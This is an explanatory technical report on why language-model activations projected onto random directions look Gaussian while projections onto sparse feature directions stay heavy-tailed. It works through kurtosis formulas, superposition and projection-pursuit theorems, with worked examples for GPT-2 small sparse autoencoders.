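# Why random directions in neural network activations look Gaussian and feature directions do not

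## What does it mean for a direction to look Gaussian?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of the work on language models concerns activations, the numbers that a layer produces as it processes text. Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they look for directions in that space that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as French text or the mention of a dog. In theory, the data along an arbitrary direction follow something close to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, while the data along a direction that corresponds to a recognisable property include far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

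### Directions and projections

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a given layer produces a list of m numbers, the activation vector x. A direction is a vector u of length one in the same m-dimensional space. The projection of x onto u is the inner product u·x, a single number that measures how far x extends along u.

A direction u "looks Gaussian" when the histogram of the network's activations projected onto u, with one projection per token over many tokens, is close to a bell curve. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected such projections at a million token positions per layer in three small language models, after rescaling every activation vector to length one.

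A single neuron is a special case of a direction, since projecting onto the first coordinate axis returns the first number in the list. In many layers, though, the axes are not special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that applying an invertible linear transformation to a set of word embeddings, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different axes. So a search for meaningful directions has to cover the whole sphere of unit vectors. In this report, a random direction is one drawn uniformly from that sphere, without regard to what the network represents.

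### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Under what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction w_i of its own, and the feature's value s_i on the current token determines how much of w_i goes into the activation vector:

x = s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + … + s_n w_n

Here n is the number of features, and each w_i has length one unless the text says otherwise. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models on this sum, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, start from it too. (The letters vary from paper to paper. The survey writes d for the number of features, and in the toy models x is the list of feature values.)

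The sum is an idealisation. Shi and colleagues state the hypothesis with an approximate equality, and in places they add a residual term for whatever the features leave out. An experimenter can read the directions w_i off the weights of a toy model, but has to estimate them in a trained language model because nobody has a list of its features.

The sparsity assumption is that most features are zero on most tokens. Elhage and colleagues motivate it by observing that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and are not part of a clause describing music. The activation probability p is the chance that a given feature is nonzero on a token, and the expected active count K = np is the average number of features that are nonzero at once. With n = 10,000 features and p = 0.01, K is 100. If the features switch on independently, the number of active features on a token varies around 100 with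 a standard deviation of about ten.

The number of features is also thought to exceed the number of dimensions, possibly by a lot. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts thousands of dimensions per layer with millions of concepts. An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if the number of features n is larger than m, some feature directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that are *nearly* perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with m.

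Some interference remains, because a projection onto one feature's direction also picks up part of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. In one toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained, five sparse features in two dimensions arranged themselves as a regular pentagon. If only one of the five features is active, with value 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1, but the projection onto each neighbouring direction is 0.31 and onto each of the other two −0.81. In thousands of dimensions, the individual overlaps can be small, but many more active features contribute to the interference.

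### Measuring heavy tails

The variance of a projection is its average squared distance from the mean. It measures spread and carries no information about shape: a bell curve and a histogram with a tall spike at zero and a few distant values can have the same variance. The usual number for the difference between those two is the excess kurtosis. For a projection z with mean z̄ it is

κ = average of (z − z̄)⁴ / [average of (z − z̄)²]² − 3

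The fourth power gives rare large deviations a lot of weight. Dividing by the squared variance removes the units, so doubling every projection leaves κ unchanged, and subtracting 3 makes κ zero for a Gaussian. κ is −1.2 for a uniform distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. "Heavy-tailed" here means only that κ is positive and does not imply a power law.

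One case is easy to do by hand. Let a feature s be zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a draw from the standard normal distribution. This is the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which *Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Bernoulli-Gaussian Signal Model* (2010) describes as long popular for sparse signals. The mean of s is zero. A standard normal variable has an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3, and s takes such values only a fraction p of the time, so the average of s² is p and the average of s⁴ is 3p. Therefore

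κ = 3p / p² − 3 = 3(1 − p)/p

At p = 0.01, the excess kurtosis is 297. The variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so an ordinary active value of 1 lies ten standard deviations from the mean. This feature is more than five standard deviations from the mean on about one token in 160, compared with about one draw in 1.7 million for a Gaussian variable.

The active values of real features don't have to be normally distributed. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the variance and fourth central moment of any variable that is zero with probability 1 − p, whatever the distribution of its nonzero values, and the excess kurtosis can be calculated from these. The middle column below uses the distribution that Elhage and colleagues chose for their synthetic data.

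| Activation probability p | Active values standard normal | Active values uniform between 0 and 1 | Active value always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 297 | 175 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 2,997 | 1,795 | 995 |

Once the feature is rare, making it ten times rarer multiplies κ by about ten in every column. The columns still differ by a factor of about three, so calculating p from a measured kurtosis requires knowing how the active values are distributed.

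One direction that Liu and Han measured shows both points. It responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. In two test sentences containing "after", the scores at that word were −22.4 and −22.7 standard deviations. Replacing "after" with "when" or "through" changed the scores to −1.0 and +1.5. (The minus sign is arbitrary because their method does not determine a direction's sign.) The kurtosis is close to the 297 from the hand calculation only by coincidence. The two scores on "after" are almost equal, which looks more like the last column of the table, where a κ of 298 corresponds to p of about 0.0033.

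Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, warn that an estimate of excess kurtosis may depend on only a few observations in the tails, and that these may be errors. This is a greater concern for sparse features, because those few observations contain the signal. A feature with p of one in 100,000 is active about ten times in a million tokens, and its measured kurtosis depends entirely on those ten activations.

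A distribution with κ = 0 is not necessarily Gaussian, either. For example, a feature that is zero on two thirds of tokens and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance has an excess kurtosis of exactly zero, but its histogram is three spikes. Hyvärinen and Oja consider such cases very rare. They are probably rare among the features discussed here too, because a feature active on about a third of tokens (p ≈ 1/3) is hardly sparse.

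### The argument and its sources

The central limit theorem is the reason to expect a Gaussian. Under this theorem, the sum of many random quantities is approximately Gaussian, almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed, as long as no single one contributes more than a small share of the total variance and they are independent or only weakly dependent. Each of these three conditions (many terms, none dominant, weak dependence) can fail in a neural network.

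The additive model turns a projection into exactly such a sum:

u·x = s_1 (u·w_1) + s_2 (u·w_2) + … + s_n (u·w_n)

A projection onto a random direction sums small contributions from many features, so its histogram is close to Gaussian. Projecting onto one feature's own direction w_j gives s_j its full weight and the other features much smaller weights, so the rare large values of s_j keep the tails heavy.

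This argument is imprecise in several places. "Many features" has to mean many *active* features, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the sum. "Much smaller" depends on how much the feature directions overlap. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a precise version of the claim about random directions.

The same reasoning was used earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals. In the standard example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. The task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. Hyvärinen and Oja derive the method from the central limit theorem. A sum of two independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable, so the *least* Gaussian combination of the recordings should be a single voice.

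Two independent features are enough to show how mixing reduces excess kurtosis. Hyvärinen and Oja use an unnormalised version of excess kurtosis, the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance. This quantity adds up over independent variables, and multiplying a variable by a number a multiplies it by a⁴. If the two features lie on perpendicular axes, each with variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis κ, we can project them onto a direction at angle θ from the first axis. The projection's variance is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle, and its excess kurtosis is κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). If κ is 297, the projection has an excess kurtosis of 297 along either axis and 148.5 midway between them, so mixing the two features equally removes half of the excess.

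However, basic ICA assumes as many sources as measurements. The mixing is then invertible, so for each source there is a projection that isolates it perfectly. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so a projection onto one feature's direction generally contains some of the others. The part of the ICA argument about feature directions therefore needs further justification before it applies here.

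Elhage and colleagues make the claim about mixtures, for networks in superposition, in a footnote to *Toy Models of Superposition*. They are discussing generative models whose designers assume that the internal variables follow a Gaussian distribution. They note that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian, but that by the central limit theorem the superposition of many of them "will gradually look more Gaussian". They speculate that the Gaussian assumption may force some of these models to use superposition. The footnote doesn't include a rate of convergence or a measurement.

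### Why departures from Gaussianity matter

Principal component analysis looks for directions of large variance, so it can miss important directions with less variance. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this with a cloud of points that forms two clusters side by side but is taller than it is wide. The direction of greatest variance is vertical, and projecting onto it merges the clusters. The horizontal projection has less variance but shows the clusters clearly, and its distribution is far from Gaussian. Projection pursuit, an older family of statistical methods, generalises from such cases and treats the Gaussian as the least interesting shape a projection can have. Searches for features by their kurtosis use the same idea.

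A stronger reason to set variance aside is that any data set with some spread in every direction can be linearly rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. This is called whitening. If the data are exactly Gaussian, whitening removes every difference between directions. In two dimensions, the density of whitened Gaussian data is proportional to exp(−(x_1² + x_2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud is round and has the same histogram in every direction. If the features themselves were Gaussian, then after whitening, any rotation of the feature directions would produce data with the same distribution, and we could not tell the true directions from the rotated ones however many tokens we had.

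In the formula for two features, the variance is 1 at every angle, whatever κ is. If κ is zero, the excess kurtosis is also the same at every angle. If κ is 297, the excess kurtosis peaks at each of the two axes, so someone who knows nothing about the features can find their directions by turning u until the kurtosis is greatest.

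## Why does a random direction look Gaussian?

Mixing two features equally removes half of their excess kurtosis. With ten thousand features, a random direction keeps only about 0.03% of it, so features with an excess kurtosis of 297 produce a histogram with an excess kurtosis of about 0.09. We can calculate this number by adding up each feature's contribution to the projection. If the features are independent, we get the same result using only the lengths of the activation vectors. But the length-based calculation also applies to data with no sparse features, which limits what we can learn about a network from a Gaussian-looking projection.

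### Adding up the features

The projection u·x is a sum in which feature i has the weight c_i = u·w_i. We can draw u by dividing a vector g of m independent standard normal numbers by its length. The inner product g·w_i is exactly standard normal, because it is a sum of independent Gaussians weighted by the entries of w_i, whose squares add up to 1. In high dimensions the length of g is almost always close to √m, so c_i is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions its typical size is about 0.03. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses this argument to study why many of the directions that sparse autoencoders learn never activate.

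No single feature dominates this sum. Among 10,000 features, the largest overlap with u is typically about four times the usual size, so that feature contributes about 16/10,000, or 0.16%, of the projection's variance.

The unnormalised excess kurtosis that Hyvärinen and Oja use adds up over independent variables because it is a cumulant, the fourth. The cumulants of a random variable are the derivatives, at zero, of the logarithm of its moment generating function. For independent variables the moment generating functions multiply, so their logarithms add, and therefore so do the cumulants, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows in a few lines. The second cumulant is the variance. The weight c_i multiplies a feature's variance by c_i² and its fourth cumulant by c_i⁴. If all the features are independent and have the same distribution, with excess kurtosis κ_s, then

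κ(u·x) = κ_s × (c_1⁴ + … + c_n⁴) / (c_1² + … + c_n²)²

This rule is exact for every direction u. The ratio on the right equals 1 if u overlaps with only one feature, and 1/n if u overlaps equally with all n features.

For a random u, the ratio is about 3/n. The average of c_i² is 1/m and the average of c_i⁴ is 3/m², since the fourth moment of a normal variable is three times its squared variance. The numerator is about 3n/m² and the denominator about n²/m², so m cancels. The ratio is three times the minimum because a random direction weights the features unevenly. If the 10,000 feature directions are also random, the ratio varies by only about 2% from one random u to the next.

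For features that are normally distributed when active, κ_s is 3(1 − p)/p, and so

κ(u·x) ≈ (3/n) × 3(1 − p)/p = 9(1 − p)/K

or about 9/K for sparse features. The total number of features has dropped out except through the expected active count K = np.

| Features n | Activation probability p | Active count K | κ of one feature | κ of a random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 297 | 0.089 |
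| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 29,997 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 297 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 2,997 | 0.90 |

Having a hundred times more features, each a hundred times rarer, does not bring the projection closer to a Gaussian. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) derives the central limit theorem from cumulants and finds that the fourth cumulant of a normalised sum of N identical variables shrinks as 1/N. This usual 1/N rate applies here too, with N = n, but each feature's excess kurtosis grows as 1/p as the features become rarer, so the projection's excess kurtosis scales as 1/(np).

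The 9 depends on the distribution of the active values a. In general, the numerator for sparse features is 3 × (average of a⁴)/(average of a²)², which is 5.4 for values uniform between 0 and 1, and 3 for features that always have the same value when active.

An excess kurtosis of 0.09 is too small to see in a plot, but it can be measured. The standard error of the excess kurtosis of N independent Gaussian draws is about √(24/N), or 0.005 for a million tokens, so a sample of that size would be easily large enough to distinguish 0.09 from zero if the tokens were close to independent.

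### How quickly the histogram approaches a bell curve

A histogram can have small excess kurtosis and still be far from Gaussian, so it helps to compare the whole distribution with the Gaussian. The usual measure is the largest difference, over all intervals, between the actual probability that the projection falls in the interval and the probability under the Gaussian.

The classical result is the Berry–Esseen theorem. As Klartag and Sodin (2010), in *Variations on the Berry-Esseen theorem*, state it, for n independent variables with mean zero and variance 1, added with equal weights, this error is at most

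C × (average of |X|³) / √n

where C is a universal constant. Johnston (2023), in *A Fast Berry-Esseen Theorem Under Minimal Density Assumptions*, notes that the variables need not be identically distributed, so the theorem also covers unequal weights. A sparse feature that is normal when active, rescaled to variance 1, has an average |X|³ of about 1.6/√p. The bound is therefore 1.6C/√K for equal weights, and about 2.5C/√K for the weights that a random direction gives. So here as well K takes the place of n.

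The square root is unavoidable if the weights are equal. Suppose every feature has the value 1 when active and u gives every feature the same weight, so the projection is proportional to the number of active features. Its histogram is a row of spikes, and at K = 100 the tallest spike contains about 4% of the tokens, whereas a Gaussian gives any single value a probability of zero. Klartag and Sodin make the same point with coin flips. If each of n flips is scored +1 or −1, the probability that the scores add up to exactly zero is about 1/√(πn/2), which is 8% for 100 flips.

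Random weights do much better. Two sets of a hundred active features no longer give the same projection, so the spikes break up. The weights also have mixed signs, which cancels most of the skewness. In the counting example with n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the skewness is about 0.1 for equal weights and typically 0.004 for random ones. Klartag and Sodin proved that for all but a fraction ρ of the weight vectors on the unit sphere in n dimensions, the error is at most

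C(ρ) × (average of X⁴) / n

where C(ρ) grows no faster than the square of log(1/ρ). The average of X⁴ for a rescaled sparse feature is 3/p, so the bound becomes 3C(ρ)/K. To halve the error, K has to double; under the Berry–Esseen bound it would have to quadruple.

This theorem does not directly cover a network in superposition. Klartag and Sodin choose their weights from the whole sphere in n dimensions, whereas the network's weights c_1, …, c_n come from a direction u in only m dimensions. If n is larger than m, these weights all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, and a statement about most weight vectors could in principle fail on that entire subspace. It won't fail for a typical arrangement of features, because if the feature directions are drawn at random, the weights are very nearly uniform on the larger sphere. For a particular arrangement and identically distributed features, Klartag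 and Sodin have a second theorem whose conditions can be checked directly. After the weights are normalised, the sum of their cubes and the sum of their fourth powers must both be of order 1/n, and the weights must not lie too close to multiples of a common number. They give the repeating pattern 1, √2, −1, −√2 as an example that meets these conditions.

Johnston proved that equal weights can also reach the rate 1/n if the variables are symmetric and take some of their values from a continuous range. This result is less useful for sparse features, because Johnston's bound has a second term that depends on how much probability lies in that range. For features that are active 1% of the time, this term becomes small only with several hundred million features.

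None of these theorems has constants tight enough to predict a histogram. For symmetric features, the leading Edgeworth correction to the Gaussian gives an error of about 0.023 × κ in the cumulative distribution. With κ = 9/K, the error is roughly 0.2/K, consistent with the Klartag–Sodin rate, or 0.002 at K = 100.

### The lengths of the activation vectors

The argument that gave the size of c_i also applies to the activation vector x of a single token. If x is fixed and only u is random, u·x is approximately normal with mean zero and variance |x|²/m, whether x is a sum of a hundred features or of one.

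Suppose we project many tokens' activation vectors onto many random directions and pool the results in one histogram. Each token contributes a bell curve whose width is proportional to the length of its activation vector, so the pooled histogram is a scale mixture of Gaussians, which is the distribution you get by drawing a variance at random and then drawing from a Gaussian with that variance. *Berry-Esseen Bounds for Typical Weighted Sums* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2017) writes a pooled projection as r times a nearly normal variable, where r² is the vector's squared length divided by its dimension, and concludes that the pooled distribution is approximately normal if and only if r² is nearly constant.

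The excess kurtosis of the mixture takes two lines. Let V = |x|²/m be the variance that belongs to a token. The average squared projection is the average of V, and the average fourth power is three times the average of V². Subtracting 3 from the ratio leaves

κ = 3 Var(|x|²) / (E|x|²)²

where E stands for the average over tokens. So the heavy tails of a pooled histogram come entirely from the variation in length.

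The formula recovers 9/K when x is a sum of sparse features with nearly perpendicular directions. In that case, |x|² is approximately the sum of the squared feature values. Its mean is K, and its variance is n(3p − p²), which is about 3K because the features are sparse. Substituting these values gives 3 × 3K/K² = 9/K.

This calculation also shows where the 9 comes from. Of the variance 3K, K comes from variation in the number of active features and 2K from variation in their strength. If every active feature has the value +1 or −1, only the first part remains, and κ falls to 3/K, which matches the result from the kurtosis rule.

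The agreement is even closer than these approximations suggest. Overlaps between feature directions add roughly 2K²/m to the variance of |x|², and so about 6/m to κ. This extra term doesn't reflect any real departure from a Gaussian. Even an exactly Gaussian cloud in m dimensions has lengths that vary a little, and the length formula would assign it an excess kurtosis of 6/m when the true value is zero. The mistake is to treat u·x as exactly normal for a fixed x, when it can never exceed |x|. Its fourth moment is 3|x|⁴/(m(m + 2)), slightly below the 3|x|⁴/m² of a normal variable. With the exact moment, both calculations give

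κ = 9(1 − p)/K × m/(m + 2)

provided that the feature directions are spread evenly enough for the projection to have the same variance in every direction. If the variance differs between directions, the pooled histogram mixes wide and narrow curves for that reason too, and its excess kurtosis is larger than that of a typical single direction.

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and p = 0.01, the squared length of the activation vector averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 18. A random projection then has an excess kurtosis of 0.089, and its histogram fits a bell curve very well near the middle but less well in the tails. Under a Gaussian, about 63 in a million tokens would fall more than four standard deviations from the mean. Under the mixture, roughly twice as many do.

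All lengths in these formulas must be measured from the average activation vector μ. Simon and colleagues split a projection into u·μ, which is the same for every token, and u·(x − μ), which varies. The constant part shifts the histogram without changing its shape, but μ is very long in some networks. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, μ is about 15 times as long as the typical variation around it, so using uncentred lengths would make κ far too small. Liu and Han rescaled every activation vector to length one, which removes much of the variation in length and therefore much of this cause of heavy tails.

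### From many directions to a single one

Someone who inspects a network looks at many tokens along one direction. A histogram that pools many directions can be Gaussian even when no single direction's histogram is. For example, if every token had the same activation vector, each direction's histogram would be a single spike, but the spikes from many random directions would together form a bell curve.

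Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, found conditions that rule this out. Their theorem concerns N fixed vectors in m dimensions and lets both N and m grow. It has two conditions, which must hold for every positive number ε, however small:

- The share of vectors whose squared length differs from σ²m by more than εm goes to zero.
- The share of pairs whose inner product is larger than εm in absolute value goes to zero.

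When nearly all the vectors have nearly the same length and nearly all pairs are nearly perpendicular, the histogram of their projections onto a random direction approaches a Gaussian with variance σ², except on a set of directions whose share of the sphere goes to zero.

The condition on pairs extends the result from the pool to a single direction. For any threshold t, the share of tokens whose projection is below t depends on u, but its average over all u depends only on the lengths of the activation vectors. The variance of this share over u is the average, over pairs of tokens, of the covariance between the events that each token's projection is below t. If two activation vectors are perpendicular, their projections onto a random u are almost independent, so the covariance is close to zero. When this is true of nearly all pairs, the share hardly depends on u, and almost every direction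 has the pooled histogram.

In the example with 10,000 features, two tokens have about a hundred active features each and share one on average. The cosine between their activation vectors is typically about 1/√m, or 0.03. Without centring, the pair condition can fail badly, because the average inner product between the activation vectors of two independently chosen tokens is |μ|². When μ is 15 times as long as the typical variation around it, the cosine between two tokens' activation vectors is typically about 0.996.

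Neither condition involves features, sparsity or independence. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, illustrate this with the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. They project the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex onto a random plane and plot them beside 1,001 draws from a Gaussian, and the two plots are hard to tell apart.

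They also consider the cross-polytope, whose corners lie at equal distances in both directions along every coordinate axis. This corresponds to exactly one feature being active on each token, with a value of +√m or −√m. Each projection then has only one term, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply, yet almost every random projection is close to Gaussian. This is because the histogram is a list of the coordinates of u, with both signs, and the coordinates of a random unit vector look like Gaussian draws. This doesn't contradict the formula 3/K, which assumes that features switch on independently. Under that assumption, a small K makes the number of active features vary a lot relative to its average, so the lengths vary too. On the cross-polytope, one feature is always active, so all the lengths are equal.

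In an example from Bobkov and colleagues, a single random angle ω determines the whole vector, whose coordinates are √2 cos(kω) and √2 sin(kω) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coordinates are uncorrelated and the vector's length is constant, so most projections are still approximately normal. Independent features in a network are therefore enough to make random projections Gaussian, but they are not required.

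### How strong the theorem is

Diaconis and Freedman proved a limit theorem, which gives no error at any particular number of dimensions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* supplies such errors for a fixed data set, and Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, for a random vector. Meckes proceeds in two stages that match the two conditions. For the pooled distribution, the distance to the Gaussian is at most

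σ(A + 2)/(m − 1)

where A is the average of the absolute difference between |x|²/σ² and m. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single projection is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one histogram into the other. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and p = 0.01, A is about 0.14m, so the bound is about 0.14 standard deviations.

The other stage deals with individual directions. It uses a related distance and the largest variance B of the data along any direction. The probability that a random direction's distance from the Gaussian differs from the average distance by more than ε is at most √(π/2) × exp(−mε²/(32B)), as long as ε is not too small. This bound falls exponentially with the dimension m, so almost all directions are about equally close to Gaussian. A large B weakens the guarantee, because when one direction has most of the variance,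 the distribution along any other direction depends on how much it overlaps with that one.

Meckes's bound on the average distance itself is much weaker. Part of it shrinks only as m^(−2/13). If the variance is 1 in every direction, getting that part down to 0.1 takes more than three million dimensions, so the bound is of little practical use for a network with a few thousand. Later results are better, though they measure distance in different ways. Dasgupta and colleagues obtain a rate of about m^(−1/4) for the distance to a scale mixture. Bobkov and colleagues reach log m/√m for uncorrelated coordinates when the length varies little enough, and report that for several of their examples, including the one built from a single angle, no rate much faster than 1/√m is possible. For a network of realistic size, the kurtosis formulas are still a better guide to what a histogram will look like,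 and the theorems are mainly useful for ruling out other large departures from a Gaussian when κ is small.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, settled whether weaker conditions would do. They would not. Suppose that, as the dimension grows, the histograms along most directions approach some common shape. Dümbgen and Zerial proved that this happens if and only if the inner product of two independent draws, divided by m, goes to zero and |x|²/m settles down to a fixed distribution. The common shape is then always a scale mixture of Gaussians, with variances drawn from that fixed distribution. It is a single Gaussian if and only if |x|²/m approaches a constant. (If the expected active count stays fixed while the dimension grows, |x|²/m keeps varying, and the limit is a true mixture.)

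For independent features along perpendicular directions, the conditions reduce to three requirements on the means and variances. The squared length of the average vector must be small compared with m, the average variance of the features must converge, and no single feature may keep a fixed share of the total variance. The last is the central limit theorem's usual requirement that no term dominate the sum.

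Because the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, a researcher who finds Gaussian histograms along random directions can conclude only that the activation vectors have similar lengths and are mostly perpendicular to one another. The corners of a simplex would give the same result, and so would a network whose activations were Gaussian in every direction and contained no sparse features. Dümbgen and Zerial call their theorem "a negative, though mathematically elegant result", and warn against believing that data are Gaussian in many dimensions because several projections look normal. Gaussian random projections are likewise weak evidence for superposition, since nearly every other hypothesis also predicts them.

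The theorem also describes only the overall shape of the histogram. *Poisson asymptotics for random projections of points on a high-dimensional sphere* (Benjamini, Schramm and Sodin, 2018) studies when the projections behave like independent Gaussian draws at the scale of the gaps between neighbouring points, and it needs a stronger condition. Duplicating a fixed fraction of the vectors preserves both of Diaconis and Freedman's conditions, but each duplicate then has exactly the same projection as its original, and independent Gaussian draws would never coincide.

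### Most directions and all directions

These theorems all describe most directions, measured by their share of the sphere. When data has sparse features, the feature directions are among the exceptions. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that a random direction has an inner product above 0.5 with a given feature direction is about 10⁻⁶⁴. Even with 10,000 features, the chance of coming that close to any of them is below 10⁻⁵⁵. Liu and Han drew 32,768 random directions per layer, and no feasible number of draws would be likely to land that close to a feature direction.

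Exceptions are easy to find when directions are not chosen at random. Dasgupta and colleagues studied images of the handwritten digit 1, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the sound "s". Typical random projections of all three datasets looked like scale mixtures of Gaussians, but projections onto the directions of greatest variance seemed to have other shapes.

Sampling error also depends on whether we consider one random direction or all directions. With N independent tokens, the histogram along one random direction differs from its true shape by an amount of order 1/√N. Dümbgen and Zerial give a bound of order √(m/N) for the largest difference over all directions, where m is the number of dimensions. For a million tokens in 768 dimensions, these are 0.001 and 0.028 before constants, so someone who searches all directions for unusual histograms has to allow for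 a much larger error than someone who draws one direction at random.

The kurtosis rule holds for every direction u, including the exceptions. The ratio Σc_i⁴ / (Σc_i²)² is close to 3/n for almost every u on the sphere. At a feature direction, one of the c_i equals 1, and the ratio can be thousands of times larger.

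## Why does a feature's own direction stay heavy-tailed, and how much survives interference?

The projection onto a feature's own direction gives that feature a weight of 1. If the feature directions are perpendicular, all other features have zero weight and the projection keeps all of the feature's excess kurtosis. In superposition, thousands of other features have small nonzero weights, so the projection keeps less of it. In an example with the dimensions of the language model GPT-2 small, a feature with an excess kurtosis of 1,472 produces a projection with an excess kurtosis of only about 1.5. This is still eight times the value along a random direction, and the feature is much easier to read on individual tokens than one would expect from such a low kurtosis.

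### Signal and cross-talk

Setting u = w_1 in the formula for a projection gives

w_1·x = s_1 + s_2 (w_1·w_2) + … + s_n (w_1·w_n)

Shi and colleagues call the first term the signal and the rest the cross-talk, another name for interference. The calculations below leave out their residual term. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish positive interference, which makes the reading of a feature too high, from negative interference, which makes it too low. When several features are active, their contributions can add up or cancel, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) concludes that projections do not reliably show whether a particular feature is active.

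If features are sparse and only weakly correlated, interference behaves like unstructured noise, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). The calculations here assume independent features, so they don't cover features that tend to fire together.

The size of the noise depends on the overlaps w_1·w_j. If the feature directions are random, these overlaps behave like the weights of a random direction, with an average square of 1/m and an average fourth power of 3/m².

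### How much interference dilutes the kurtosis

The kurtosis rule needs two sums over the weights c_j = w_1·w_j. The first weight contributes 1 to each sum. The other n − 1 weights add about n/m to the sum of squares and about 3n/m² to the sum of fourth powers. For random feature directions, then,

κ(w_1·x) ≈ κ_s × (1 + 3n/m²) / (1 + n/m)²

where κ_s is the excess kurtosis of a single feature.

*GPT2 Small SAEs*, a set of twelve sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, provides realistic sizes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Here, each activation vector has m = 768 numbers, and each autoencoder learns 32 times as many directions, so n = 24,576. Suppose K = 50 features are active on an average token and active values are standard normal. Then p is about 0.002, and κ_s is 1,472.

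The sum of squares is 1 + 32 = 33, and the sum of fourth powers is 1 + 0.125. The feature direction therefore keeps 1.125/33², or about 0.1%, of the feature's excess kurtosis, which leaves the direction with an excess kurtosis of 1.5. The 9/K formula gives about 0.18 for a random direction.

Without superposition, the same 768 dimensions could hold 768 perpendicular features. With K still at 50, each would be active on 6.5% of tokens, so κ_s would be only 43. The kurtosis would be the full 43 along a feature direction and 0.17 along a random direction. Superposition therefore barely changes the kurtosis along a random direction but reduces it along a feature direction from 43 to 1.5, even though the superposed features are themselves much more heavy-tailed.

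| Features n | Feature directions | κ, random direction | κ, feature direction | Feature's share of the variance along its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | perpendicular | 0.17 | 43 | 100% |
| 768 | random | 0.17 | 11 | 50% |
| 24,576 | random | 0.18 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 196,608 | random | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.39% |
| 1,000,000 | random | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08% |

The last column accounts for most of the loss. Feature 1 contributes a variance of p = 0.002 to the projection, while the interference contributes K/m = 0.065, so the feature's share of the variance is 1/33. A feature's contribution to the excess kurtosis is κ_s times the square of this share, which here is 1,472/33², or 1.35. The interference adds another 0.17 because it is also a sum of sparse features.

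When n is much larger than m, the formula simplifies to

κ(w_1·x) ≈ 3m²/(nK) + 9/K

The first term is what the feature adds, and the second is the value for a random direction. With K fixed, doubling the number of features makes each one half as frequent. This doubles κ_s but halves the feature's share of the variance. The square of that share falls by a factor of four, so the feature's contribution is halved.

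### When the contrast fades

Dividing the simplified formula by 9/K gives the contrast between a feature direction and a random one:

contrast ≈ 1 + m²/(3n)

Neither K nor the distribution of active values affects the contrast, because both kurtoses are proportional to κ_s. The contrast falls to 2 when n reaches m²/3, which is about 197,000 features in 768 dimensions, and to 1.2 at a million features.

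The difference between feature directions and random ones shrinks gradually as the number of features passes m²/3. With 197,000 features, kurtosis varies by only about 0.4% between random directions, so a feature direction with twice the usual kurtosis still stands out if there are enough tokens to measure it. With far more features, the difference becomes small compared with sampling error.

In some arrangements, a feature's own direction is no more heavy-tailed than any other. An example is the regular pentagon of five features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. For any direction u in the plane, the squares of its overlaps with the five features add up to 2.5 and the fourth powers to 1.875. Every direction therefore has exactly 30% of a single feature's excess kurtosis, and a search for the largest kurtosis would not favour the feature directions. Even so, a feature that is active alone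 gives its largest projection along its own direction, so anyone who already knows the five directions can easily identify it.

The m² has a geometric explanation. The fourth power of w_i·w_j equals the squared inner product of two m × m matrices, w_i w_iᵀ and w_j w_jᵀ. Symmetric m × m matrices form a space of m(m + 1)/2 dimensions, so once n is of that order, the matrices start to crowd one another, as the feature directions did when n passed m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the same number is the upper limit on n for an equiangular tight frame, the most even arrangement possible, in which all directions overlap equally. In their toy models, roughly m²/2 of the more frequent features came close to such an arrangement.

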